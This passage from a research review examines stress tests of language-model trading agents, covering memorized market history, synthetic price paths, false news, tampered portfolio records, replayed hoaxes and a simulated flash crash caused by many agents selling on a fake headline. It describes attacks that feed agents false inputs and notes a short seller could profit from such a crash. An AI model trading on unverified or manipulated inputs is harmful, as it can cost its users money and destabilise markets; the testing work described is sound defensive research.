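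Contradictory sources make a harder test. The same benchmark marks a story as confirmed if it appears in an official filing, in the company's own press release or in two independent outlets. The Emulex hoax would probably have counted as confirmed. A tester could replay that case, add a denial from the company ten minutes later and see whether the agent reverses its trade.

Testers can alter prices too. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of past cryptocurrency prices: one unchanged, one with 2% random noise and occasional spikes in volume, one with false breakouts from a price range, and one with false signals aimed at popular trading rules. The tester has to specify whether the agent trades at the altered prices or only sees them. Trading at them simulates a strange market, while only seeing them simulates a faulty data feed, where the agent pays a price it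 did not expect.

A stale feed can make the volatility-based agent buy stock during a crash. Suppose the agent measures volatility over the last 20 five-minute periods and the feed freezes for ten of them. Half its measurements are now zero, so its volatility estimate falls by 29%. The market looks calmer, so the agent buys 41% more stock if it still has cash.

### When the model remembers the crash

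A language model trained on accounts of the 2020 recovery could pass a replay of the 2020 crash by recalling that prices rebounded and holding its shares through the fall, but still fail in a crash that isn't in its training data.

Telling a model to ignore events after a certain date does not stop it from using what it memorized about them. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in later quarters. It was right 98% of the time for quarters within its training data and 40% of the time for quarters after that data ended.

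In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five trading agents on market data from 2021 and from 2024, after their model's training data ended. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second. The model's memory of 2021 may not explain the whole drop, because different stocks did well in the two periods. When the team altered the news, prices and other data the agents received, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. The agents may have relied on memory, or they may have made the same prediction whatever data they received.

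A model can remember past market moves without using them in its forecasts. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, GPT-5.6 Luna recalled how individual stocks moved in 2022, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between its answers and the real moves, but its forecasts did not improve when it was given the companies' names. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests separately whether a model has memorized an outcome and whether that memory affects its forecast.

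The four main remedies have different costs.

| Remedy | Protection against memory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recent data | Good, until a newer model comes out | The period is short and may contain no crash |
| Altered names and dates | Partial, and weaker for text than for prices | Removes useful information along with the names |
| Synthetic paths | Good, since no model has seen them | The market may be unrealistic, and the news has to be invented too |
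| Live trials | Complete | Slow, impossible to repeat, and no crash on demand |

Stress tests can use market data from after a model's training cutoff. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the 82 trading days from March 3 to June 30, 2025, which include the April tariff shock. The models it tested were trained on data from before this period, but newer models' training data can include it. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, has training data up to June 2026. The researchers plan to keep updating the period, but a new period may not include a crash.

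Zhu and colleagues replaced stock names and dates with codes, then asked ten language models to identify them from the prices and related figures. The best model included the right stock in its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and none found both the stock and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time. One model they studied described a stock as a "defensive blue-chip" and bought more when given its name, but made no trades in any of 25 cases when given the same numbers under a code. These tests did not cover March 2020, and a fall of a third in 23 trading days might be recognizable from the prices alone.

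Text is harder to disguise. GPT-4o identified every Apple, Meta and Microsoft earnings call in the study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, even with names, numbers, places and dates removed from the transcripts. Removing these details also makes the text less useful. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company cutting 10,000 jobs, which is a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may be a good one at a profitable technology company. They also had models predict credit downgrades from calls held after the training data ended, so that memory could not help, and the predictions were still worse with names and numbers removed. A poor score on disguised text therefore does not prove that the model had been relying on memory.

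An agent in a live trial cannot have seen future market data, but the trial cannot be repeated. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* gives the example of a 50-day live benchmark that nobody can rerun for a new model. So two agents are comparable only if they traded on the same days.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) instead tries to reduce the influence of memory while the model writes its answer. It builds on a method that compares the model's output with and without the information in the prompt. A tester would still need to check whether this changes what the agent does in a market crash.

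No single method is enough. Synthetic crashes let the tester control the severity, while recent data and live trials can show whether the agent behaves similarly in a real market.

### Do generated paths behave like real markets?

Researchers check generated prices against "stylized facts", patterns that appear in many real markets. *High-Quality Synthetic Financial Time-Series using a GAN-Diffusion Framework* (2026) lists several, including fat tails (extreme moves are more common than a bell curve predicts) and volatility clustering (large moves tend to follow large moves). Another is the leverage effect, in which volatility rises after prices fall.

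Fat tails make the extreme moves in a stress test much more likely. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates a market of traders who learn, checks for a tail exponent of about three. With that exponent, a large move becomes about eight times rarer when its size doubles, whereas under a bell curve, a move of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than a move of three.

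*Synthetic Financial Data Generation for Enhanced Financial Modelling* (2025) compared three data generators on S&P 500 returns. TimeGAN, which trains one network to produce data and another to spot fakes, came closest to the real distribution of returns. A variational autoencoder, which compresses data and then reconstructs it, produced too little variation in volatile periods, so a market-crash test built on its data would be too easy. *SBBTS* (2026) reproduced the main correlations between assets and over time, but its patterns over time were smoother than real ones.

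*Beyond Visual Realism* (2026) notes that generated prices can look convincing but lack volatility clustering. The paper's model reproduces the stylized facts, but it was trained to match them, so reproducing them is weak evidence of realism.

Stocks tend to fall together in a crisis, and this is the hardest pattern to reproduce. Suppose a generator uses a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between two stocks. When one has its worst day in 100, the other has a day that bad about 13% of the time. For the worst day in 1,000, this happens only about 5% of the time. The generator therefore makes the stocks less likely to crash together as the crash gets more severe.

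*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) warns that a model can match each asset's behavior and the overall correlations and still produce crises with the wrong cause. *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (2026) proves that a generator must preserve how assets behave together at the extremes to get the probabilities of rare joint losses right to a first approximation, so checking the average correlation is not enough.

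Testers can train a generator on data up to the end of 2019 and check whether its output includes anything like March 2020, both in the size of the falls and in how many stocks fell together. They can repeat the check for 2008 and April 2025, but there are too few such crises to measure precisely how often a generator should produce one.

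## Testing a single trading agent

To test one agent, researchers run it twice on the same period of market data, once with clean inputs and once with a disturbance, and compare the results. They need more than one measure because a disturbance can raise an agent's return while making its trading much riskier.

### Disturbing one part at a time

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides a trading agent into four components: the market information it reads, the strategy it forms, its records of its own portfolio, and the tools that place its orders. The paper describes disturbances for all four but tests only those for the first three.

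The team tested adaptive agents, which choose which tools to call and when, and procedural agents, which always go through the same stages of analysis, decision and trading. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 during October 2025, with no fees or other trading costs. The table gives each agent's return and largest drawdown for the month.

| What the agent received | Adaptive: return | Adaptive: drawdown | Procedural: return | Procedural: drawdown |
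|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 7.8% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| False news with true prices | 5.3% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| Instructions with key signals reversed | 0.9% | 8.1% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| False trades in its stored records | 1.9% | 3.4% | −0.2% | 1.7% |
| False reading of its current holdings | 9.8% | 3.1% | −61.0% | 92.0% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that small disturbances can cause large drawdowns in both kinds of agent. Their numbers support this only for the procedural agent under one disturbance. If failure were defined as a 20% drawdown, seven of the eight disturbed runs would have passed.

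However, drawdown doesn't measure all of the damage. With reversed instructions, the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had nearly all its money in a single stock. The backtest left out trading costs, so a real account making that many trades would have done worse.

The false-news results should be compared with a run on real news, because the clean adaptive agent received no news. With real news, it earned 11.6% with a drawdown of 4.7%, and its largest holding reached 80% of the portfolio, up from 39% without news. False news cut the return to 5.3% but left the drawdown and the largest holding (77%) almost unchanged. The concentration therefore came mainly from trading on news, true or false. The procedural agent has no matching run with real news, so its 5.8% return is weak evidence of how false news affected it.

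### From a false reading to a 92% drawdown

The procedural agent's collapse began with an error in one number, and the same loop repeated throughout the month:

1. Before each decision, the agent checked how many shares it held. For certain stocks, the altered reading always showed a positive number.
2. The agent decided to reduce those holdings and sold some shares.
3. At the next check, the reading had not changed, so the agent sold again.
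4. When it had no real shares left, it continued with short sales, which means selling borrowed shares that it would later have to buy back.
5. The sales brought in cash, so the cash balance rose while the debt in shares grew.
6. The market went up, which made the borrowed shares more expensive to buy back.

The agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times the value of its portfolio, compared with 21% in the clean run. At that size, a 10% rise in the borrowed stocks costs 65% of the portfolio. Yan and colleagues found that the timing of the agent's trades was largely unchanged. Its analysis still worked, but it was trading on false information about its own portfolio.

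A US broker would normally refuse further short sales long before positions reached that size, so a real customer would probably lose less. The agent might have no such limit. Wang and Saxena audited the published code of seven academic trading agents and found that none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale at a set loss) outside the language model.

For the adaptive agent, the team set the false reading to zero. The agent kept buying a stock it already owned, and its largest holding rose to 63% of the portfolio. Because the market was rising, the agent earned 9.8% instead of 7.8%, so a tester who looked only at returns would have recorded the fault as an improvement.

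Some errors outlast the disturbance that caused them. In another test, a compromised data tool showed Microsoft and Apple shares falling by about 60% in a day and recovering the next. The adaptive agent bought both during the false crash and sold everything during the false recovery. On the third day, it wrongly reported that it still held nine Apple shares and decided to keep them. A test that ended with the recovery would have recorded two sensible trades and missed this error. Comparing the agent's stated holdings with the broker's records before every order would catch both this mistake and the false readings.

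### Crypto trading with manipulated prices

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 language models on their four versions of past cryptocurrency prices. They scored each model out of 100 on its return (35%), Sharpe ratio (30%), share of winning trades (20%) and drawdown (15%).

| Model | Unchanged prices | Random noise | False breakouts | False trading signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
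| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Seven other models | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |

The seven models in the last row scored nearly the same whatever happened to the prices. Yuan and colleagues think that these models followed a fixed strategy, such as making very few trades or buying and holding. The vision-language models that answered driving questions equally well without the image had the same problem. Testing two dummy agents, one that never trades and one that buys on the first day and holds, would show what an agent can score without reacting to prices.

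GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 scored higher, and their scores varied by no more than 2.5 points. They may have coped with the manipulation or used a strategy that ignored the signals it targeted. GPT-4o did better on two of the manipulated versions than on the real prices, which is hard to explain as adaptation. These scores don't show that any model noticed the manipulation and changed its strategy in response.

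Gemma3-27B lost 28 points when Yuan and colleagues added random noise to the prices, which was meant to be the mildest change, but only 7 to 9 points in the two harsher versions. They describe it as the easiest model to exploit. Its score with noise was its worst, but still slightly higher than that of any of the seven inactive models on the same prices, so choosing one of those for its stability would not have produced a better score. The crypto section had only six tasks and each model ran once, so chance may explain much of the 28-point drop.

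### Does longer reasoning help?

Yuan and colleagues tested longer reasoning on one model, Qwen3-32B. Longer reasoning raised the model's score for looking up financial facts from 14.4 to 40.5, but its crypto score by only 0.3 points. Qwen3-32B was one of the seven models that barely responded to the market, so the comparison can't show whether more reasoning would help a model that trades actively.

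Chen and colleagues compared two versions of a larger model, Qwen3-235B, on US stocks. The reasoning version earned 2.5% and the standard version 2.4%, but the reasoning version had a larger drawdown, 14.9% compared with 11.2%. Across the models they tested, reasoning versions made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more often wrote orders in a format the trading system could not read. During a crash, an unreadable sell order could cost more than a small error in the number of shares.

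The models still make calculation errors in more complicated trades. Yuan and colleagues also tested them on options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a set price. The models scored 80 to 93 out of 100 for calculating the maximum profit and loss of a position, but only 18 to 53 for calculating how its value responds to changes in the stock price, volatility and time, even though they had an options calculator available. An agent that makes these errors could buy options to protect itself against a crash and end up with far less protection than it had calculated.

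### One headline, 324 decisions

Wang and Saxena used a simpler method, a decision probe, in which they asked a model for a single trade in each of many situations. They combined nine recent price changes, from −6% to +6% over five minutes, with three stocks and two kinds of position, one just bought and one already 3% below its purchase price. Each combination appeared with and without a headline, which makes 9 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 market snapshots. They showed each model every snapshot three times, for 324 decisions per model.

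The headline was an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. The model held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold.

| Model | Sold after the headline | Behavior without the headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the position was already losing money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Bought after some falls if the position was new (up to 67%), sold after some if it was losing money (up to 33%) |

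Nearly every sale after the headline covered the whole position. None of the models typically sold half and waited for more information.

The headline results are much more reliable than the others because each is based on 162 decisions, while each percentage for a particular price change and position is based on nine. DeepSeek's 89% is eight sales out of nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to almost 100%. The probe therefore shows that the models react differently to falling prices, but it measures those differences only roughly.

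The pattern held with different headlines and a more elaborate prompt. The team tried headlines about a cut in a company's profit forecast and the resignation of its chief executive. They also wrote a prompt that imitated a system with several agents, in which analysts summarized the market and a risk manager urged caution. DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each headline and prompt, and Luna sold in at least 20. With the elaborate prompt and no headline, the models sold in only four or five of 27 cases.

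Telling the models what kind of investor they were trading for had more effect. Wang and Saxena used five descriptions, including a long-term saver, a value investor, a retiree and a day trader. Across the five, sales after the headline fell from 100% to 67% for DeepSeek and from 77% to 53% for Luna, because the models held the shares when trading for the long-term saver or the value investor. A company could therefore get a better result by rewriting one sentence of the prompt, but its agent might then also hold through true bad news.

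Selling can be the right response to a headline about an accounting investigation, since a real investigation often lowers the share price. The mistake is selling everything because of an unsourced report. A stronger test would pair each unsourced report with the same news in an official filing. An agent that sells in both cases is too trusting. One that holds in both cases may be ignoring the news, yet it would get a perfect score on a test that used only false headlines.

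### Recognizing an old hoax

Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. They kept the wording close to the originals but replaced Emulex with one of the probe's stocks. In the AP tweet, they changed "Barack Obama" to "the President".

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | Sold in 100% | Sold in 100% | Sold in 100% |
| AP tweet about the White House, 2013 | Almost always held | Sold in 99% | Sold in 96% |
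| False report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Almost always held | Sold in 99% | Sold in 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | Sold in 0% | Sold in 25% | Sold in 97% |

Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the news needed confirmation. It was not this cautious about the press release. Company press releases are usually genuine, so selling on one is a more understandable mistake than selling on a stray tweet. The probe also gave the models no way to look for a denial, whereas a deployed agent with web search could look for one.

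When the team restored Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, compared with 96% without the name. Of the 116 replies in which it did not sell, 98 mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Gemini seems to have recalled the event instead of judging whether the claim was believable.

Some of those replies may have another explanation. Obama left office in 2017, so a model can tell the tweet is out of date without knowing about the hack. Testing a version with the current president's name would separate the two explanations. Either way, a tester who used only the original tweet would have concluded that Gemini usually resists this kind of hoax, even though changing one name made it sell almost every time.

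### Falling markets

The agents in Chen and colleagues' main test traded shares in 20 large US companies through the April 2025 tariff shock. All 13 models had smaller drawdowns (11.2% to 14.9%) than a portfolio invested equally in all 20 stocks (15.2%). Each agent started with only cash, while the comparison portfolio was fully invested from the first day, so some of the difference may come from holding cash when prices fell.

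The team also compared a falling market, from January to April 2025, with a rising one, from May to August. Every agent earned less than the buy-and-hold portfolio in the first period and more in the second. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place among the models to first.

These results only partly agree with the earlier ones from Li and colleagues, whose agents also did badly in falling markets but were too cautious in rising ones as well. In the slow decline of 2022, holding less stock was enough to limit the losses. The April 2025 crash took only days and the market rebounded sharply in one session, so an agent that sold late could suffer most of the fall and miss the recovery. This might explain why the same caution helps in one downturn and hurts in another, but testing it would require data on the agents' daily holdings.

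Differences between individual models are less certain. Kimi-K2 earned 1.5 percentage points more than the buy-and-hold portfolio in the main test, but the standard deviation of its returns across repeated runs was 1.7 points, and GPT-OSS-120B's was 3.9. The team ran each model three times, which is too few to rank models a point or two apart.

Chen and colleagues also removed some of the agents' information, much as a driving test removes a sensor. Without news, Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4%, and without news or company financial data it fell to 0.6%. GPT-OSS-120B's return was −1.2% with or without news, and −3.4% without news or financial data. Less information would be expected to lower returns, but these changes are also small compared with the variation between runs.

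### What the agent asked for and what it was allowed to do

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* replays the 2022 fall in technology shares and the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank with the dates hidden. Four models made 12 decisions in each crisis, choosing among 51 stocks. The largest drawdown was only 5.3%, mostly because fixed risk rules constrained the models' decisions before they became trades.

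In the 2022 replay, the rules changed more than 90%, by value, of the positions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro requested. GPT-5.5 lost 2.7% in all three versions of the replay, even though it got different feedback about its earlier trades in each. When the rules change almost every order, the result shows how safe the rules are but provides little evidence about the model.

The original requests were sometimes alarming. In a separate test with hourly prices, GPT-5.5 asked to put 160% of the portfolio into Alphabet's two classes of shares, whose returns had a correlation of 0.994. It described each class as a promising stock in its own right. The risk rules cut the combined position to 9.5%.

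For every decision, a test should therefore record the position the agent requested, the position the rules allowed, and the trade that went through. If a later version of the product loosens the rules, the tester can use the requested positions to estimate what the agent might do. Simulating the same crisis with the rules switched off would give a more direct answer.

### Signs that come before a loss

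An agent's written plans might help predict when its portfolio will start to fall. Xue tested this idea on eight runs in which language models traded the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether for 52 weeks. Software turned each weekly plan into a list of numbers representing its wording or meaning. Xue then compared how much these lists varied in the four weeks before a portfolio low with how much they varied in ordinary weeks.

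The plans were less varied before the low points in 85% to 97.5% of 80 cases, depending on how the software represented the text. The models' vocabulary remained about as diverse as before, so they were not simply repeating themselves. Xue interprets the change as a sign that the agent's financial reasoning had narrowed.

The result is interesting but can't yet be used as an alarm. Each 52-week run had ten low points, so much of the year fell within four weeks of one. The runs also covered the same assets in largely the same market, so the 80 cases amount to far fewer independent ones. The four plans may also look less varied because they were compared with a larger group of ordinary ones. Repeating the comparison with random sets of four ordinary weeks would show how much of the effect comes from group size.

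The sign also became less consistent when the models returned only their target positions, without an explanation. GPT-5.5's positions still became less varied before losses, and Claude's did slightly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not. To use the sign as an alarm, a tester would have to set a threshold in advance, apply it to a different year, and count both the losses it predicted and the false warnings.

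False warnings can increase a trading agent's losses. Xue gave three models false reports that their recent orders had broken risk limits, been rejected and cost too much to carry out. All three requested smaller positions toward the end of the run. GPT-5.5's loss grew from 22.5% to 31.0% and Claude's from 16.9% to 25.7%, while Gemini's shrank from 19.9% to 18.3%.

Each result comes from a single run, and returns appear to vary widely between runs. With true reports, Gemini lost 19.9% in this experiment but 30.8% in what appears to be the same test elsewhere in the paper, a gap larger than any effect of the false reports. The models' smaller requests are some evidence that they treated the false reports as true, but the changes in return are not reliable evidence of harm.

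### Would a deployed agent do the same?

Most of these experiments cover too little time to measure returns well. The clean adaptive agent in *TradeTrap* had an annual volatility of 13.7%, or about 4 percentage points over one month (13.7 divided by the square root of 12). Running every version on the same month removes some of this chance variation, but a gap of two or three points between single runs is still weak evidence. The 92% drawdown is stronger evidence because its cause can be traced in the records. A tester with little data should give more weight to failures that can be traced step by step than to small changes in return.

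**Prompts and frameworks.** The agent that a customer uses has its own prompt, tools and limits, which may matter more than the choice of model. In live trials with stocks and cryptocurrencies, changing the framework around a language model altered behavior more than changing the model did. Published descriptions of a framework can be inaccurate. Wang and Saxena found that QuantAgent's released code contained neither the risk-management agent nor the stop-loss described in its paper. Companies should therefore test the finished product with the settings customers will use.

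**New models.** Developers replace models faster than researchers can publish results about them. By October 2026, TradingAgents, a widely used academic framework, was using GPT-6 Sol by default, which is newer than any model in these experiments. Two of the three models in the headline probe were also "flash" versions, built for speed and low cost. The published percentages may already be wrong for the agents now in use. But the probe needs only 324 short answers per model, so a company can repeat it after every update and compare the new answers with the old ones.

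All of these experiments used language models, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement-learning traders. False information about its holdings could mislead such an agent too, and a market unlike its training period might affect it more than it would affect a language model. A tester can train the agent on calm years and run it on turbulent ones with no risk that it has read about the crash.

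**Speed.** A backtest that allows one trade a day cannot show what happens within an hour. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. At that speed, an agent could have made about four decisions during the 16-minute Emulex crash, each based on prices that were minutes old by the time it placed an order. Testers can account for this delay by running the agent at its real speed and filling each order at the price when it arrives.

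**Recorded prices do not respond to the agent's trades**, but this error is tiny for one small account. About 20 million Microsoft shares change hands on a typical day. With a daily volatility of 1.5% and the usual constant of 0.5, the square-root law predicts that selling 300 shares would move the price by about 0.003% (1.5% × 0.5 × √(300/20,000,000)). The error may not be tiny if hundreds of accounts sell on the same headline.

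## Testing many trading agents in one market

If 400 agents each hold 300 shares of the same stock and read the same false headline, they may sell 120,000 shares within minutes. Agents that ignored the headline may then sell because the price is falling and their positions are losing money. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), which tests single agents with false news, notes that a backtest can't show how many agents it takes to start a crash. Finding that number requires a simulated market in which the agents' orders move the price.

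### Why the mistakes do not cancel out

If agents made independent mistakes, some would buy while others sold, and the errors would mostly cancel. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for what happens when the mistakes are correlated:

Variance of the average error = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Here *N* is the number of agents, *σ*² is the variance of one agent's errors, and *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of any two agents. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not.

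The team gave seven language models 64 invented market situations and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not reduce it below 0.010. A large group of such models is therefore about as reliable as two independent ones.

More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. A market may therefore gain little diversity from using models made by different companies. However, the evidence comes from only 21 pairs of models. Each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests overstate how certain the results are.

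### A simulated market for one stock

Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock, in steps of one second. The stock's true value is always $100. The market has four rules:

1. **Price.** Each second, the price changes by *λ* times the net number of shares bought, plus random noise with a standard deviation of one cent.
2. **Value traders.** These traders know the true value. For every dollar that the price is below $100, they buy 80 shares a second, and they sell at the same rate when it is above.
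3. **Liquidity.** The price impact *λ* starts at $0.0004 per share and rises up to fivefold when the last 60 seconds were volatile. This imitates 2010, when liquidity thinned as volatility rose.
4. **Agents.** Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, about as long as the TradingAgents framework needs. The agents' turns are staggered. They buy, sell or hold with the probabilities measured in the headline probe, and an agent that sells puts its whole position into one order.

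One of three shocks arrives at minute ten.

| Shock | Fall in price with no agents in the market |
|---|---|
| Fake headline about an accounting investigation, which reaches 14 in 15 agents on average | 0.1% |
| A program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| An outside crash, in which a program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

Steady selling pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as others sell. The smaller program sells 200 shares a second, so the price should settle about $2.50 below $100 (200/80), close to the simulated 2.6%. The same calculation gives a drop of $9.17 for the outside crash.

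Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times with the same 50 sequences of random noise, so that differences between settings came from the agents or the controls. They counted a flash crash when the price fell at least 5% below the true value.

### How many agents cause a crash

When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The rates for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these.

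Together, 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the smaller program sells. The program takes 600 seconds to sell them, but the agents' orders arrive within 240 seconds. If those orders arrived at an even pace, the agents would sell 500 shares a second and the price would fall by $6.25, or about $5.80 excluding the agents that never see the headline. In the simulation, the price fell by an average of 9.6%.

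The difference probably comes from orders that happen to arrive close together. One 300-share order moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents when liquidity is thin, and the value traders need time to buy the shares. This would also explain why 200 agents were usually enough to cause a crash. If they sold at an even pace, the price would fall by only about 3%, and when Wang and Saxena kept liquidity constant, 200 agents caused no crashes.

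In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed near $100 for four minutes after the headline, dropped to about $91, and recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. On average, the agents' owners ended 5.2% behind investors who had held their shares. Someone who had sold the stock short before posting the headline would have profited.

DeepSeek's agents also made crashes worse without any false news, because they sold when the price fell and their positions were losing money. With 300 of them, the smaller program's 2.6% fall became a flash crash in 94% of runs. The outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. Gemini's agents bought during some of the dips, so 400 of them deepened the outside crash only to 10.8%. Luna's agents never traded on price alone and did not change its depth.

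These results depend on only nine probe answers for each market situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled the answers, the 17.3% figure stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. The crash rate for 300 DeepSeek agents under the smaller program ranged from 40% to 100%, so the 94% is only a rough estimate.

The team also replaced the stored probabilities with 10,003 live calls to Luna during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400, the same as with stored probabilities. This supports the main result but provides little evidence about selling on falling prices, because Luna is the model that doesn't sell when prices fall.

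### Comparing the controls

The next table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents under each control.

| Control | Fake headline | Smaller sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit that halts trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
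| Rule-based freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze, loss limit and corroboration | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

**Exchange pause.** US exchanges stop a large stock from trading more than 5% away from its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. None of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents triggered a pause, because the average fell along with the price. For example, if the price falls evenly from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, just below the price. The outside crash triggered about two pauses per run, but the agents still made the crash deeper.

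With source corroboration, an agent acts on a headline only if a second source confirms it. This prevents the crash caused by the headline but does nothing when agents sell because the price is falling. The check also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. The check could fail this way if the second outlet copies the first.

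A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The agent keeps its shares, so it can't deepen a crash that is already under way. After the fake headline, 6% of runs still crashed because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

**Rule-based freeze.** Software outside the language model blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three calm-market standard deviations within 60 seconds. This was the best single control across the three shocks because it stopped orders that were about to reach the market.

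The freeze also causes false alarms. It triggers at three standard deviations, which in this market is a fall of roughly 0.2%, and two agents selling in the same minute can cause that. In an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Together with the loss limit, the looser freeze still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents. Extreme moves are more common in real prices than in a simulation with bell-curve noise, so false alarms would probably be more common too.

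To test whether a freeze traps investors when bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the stock's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held the stock. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

### Why a stop-loss made things worse

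A loss limit can also be a stop-loss, which sells the position instead of halting the agent. With a stop-loss set at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The other 50 may be the runs that combined the smaller sell program with Luna's agents, where the price fell only 2.6%, which would not have triggered the stop-loss.

If every agent bought at about $100, every stop-loss triggers at about $97. The first sales push the price down further, which triggers more sales, and the value traders cannot buy fast enough. If all 400 orders arrived in the same second, they would lower the price by $48 (120,000 × $0.0004) even before liquidity thinned. All 150 runs of the outside crash still collapsed with the freeze in place, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

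Real investors buy at different prices, which would spread out their stop-loss triggers and probably weaken the chain reaction. But a stop-loss that protects one agent in a backtest can still be dangerous when hundreds of agents use the same rule. In a single-agent test, the stop-loss would look better than the halt whenever the price kept falling after the sale.

### Changing the assumptions

Many choices in the simulation could have produced the crash artificially, so Wang and Saxena changed them one at a time. The table shows results for DeepSeek's agents, except in the row with mixed models. Most rows use 30 runs instead of 50.

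| Change | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, without agents and with 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 9.2%, 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 9.2%, 35.9% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6%, 8.6% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 9.2%, 17.3% |
| Each agent has its own decision cycle | 0% | 13% | 9.2%, 13.3% |
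| Mix of three models | 92% | 100% | 9.2%, 12.8% |
| Mix of five investor types | 4% | 100% | 9.2%, 14.1% |

Timing matters most. In the standard version, the agents acted at different moments, but all within the same 240 seconds. Giving each agent its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds spread out the selling and cut headline crashes with 400 agents to 13% of runs. This is probably more realistic, since real agents run on many different schedules. It raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but 600 agents still caused one in 97% of runs.

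Splitting each sale into four smaller orders had a similar effect, preventing every headline crash with 200 agents but none with 400. Faster decisions made the outside crash much worse because the agents sold while the price was still falling.

Mixing models hardly affected the headline crash because all three models usually sell on that headline. Mixing models helped more in the outside crash, where a third of the agents followed Luna and ignored the price. Mixing investor types raised the number of agents needed for a headline crash, but it also added momentum traders, who sell when prices fall. With that mix, 400 Luna agents turned the smaller program into a flash crash in every run, but in none when all the agents had the original prompt.

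The number of agents needed to make a crash nearly certain rose roughly in proportion to the market's depth. It was about 600, 1,500 and 3,000 agents when the team made the market two, five and ten times deeper. For comparison, 1,500 agents is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that Robinhood reported, but each would have to hold $30,000 of the same stock and sell it on the same news.

### What the simulated market leaves out

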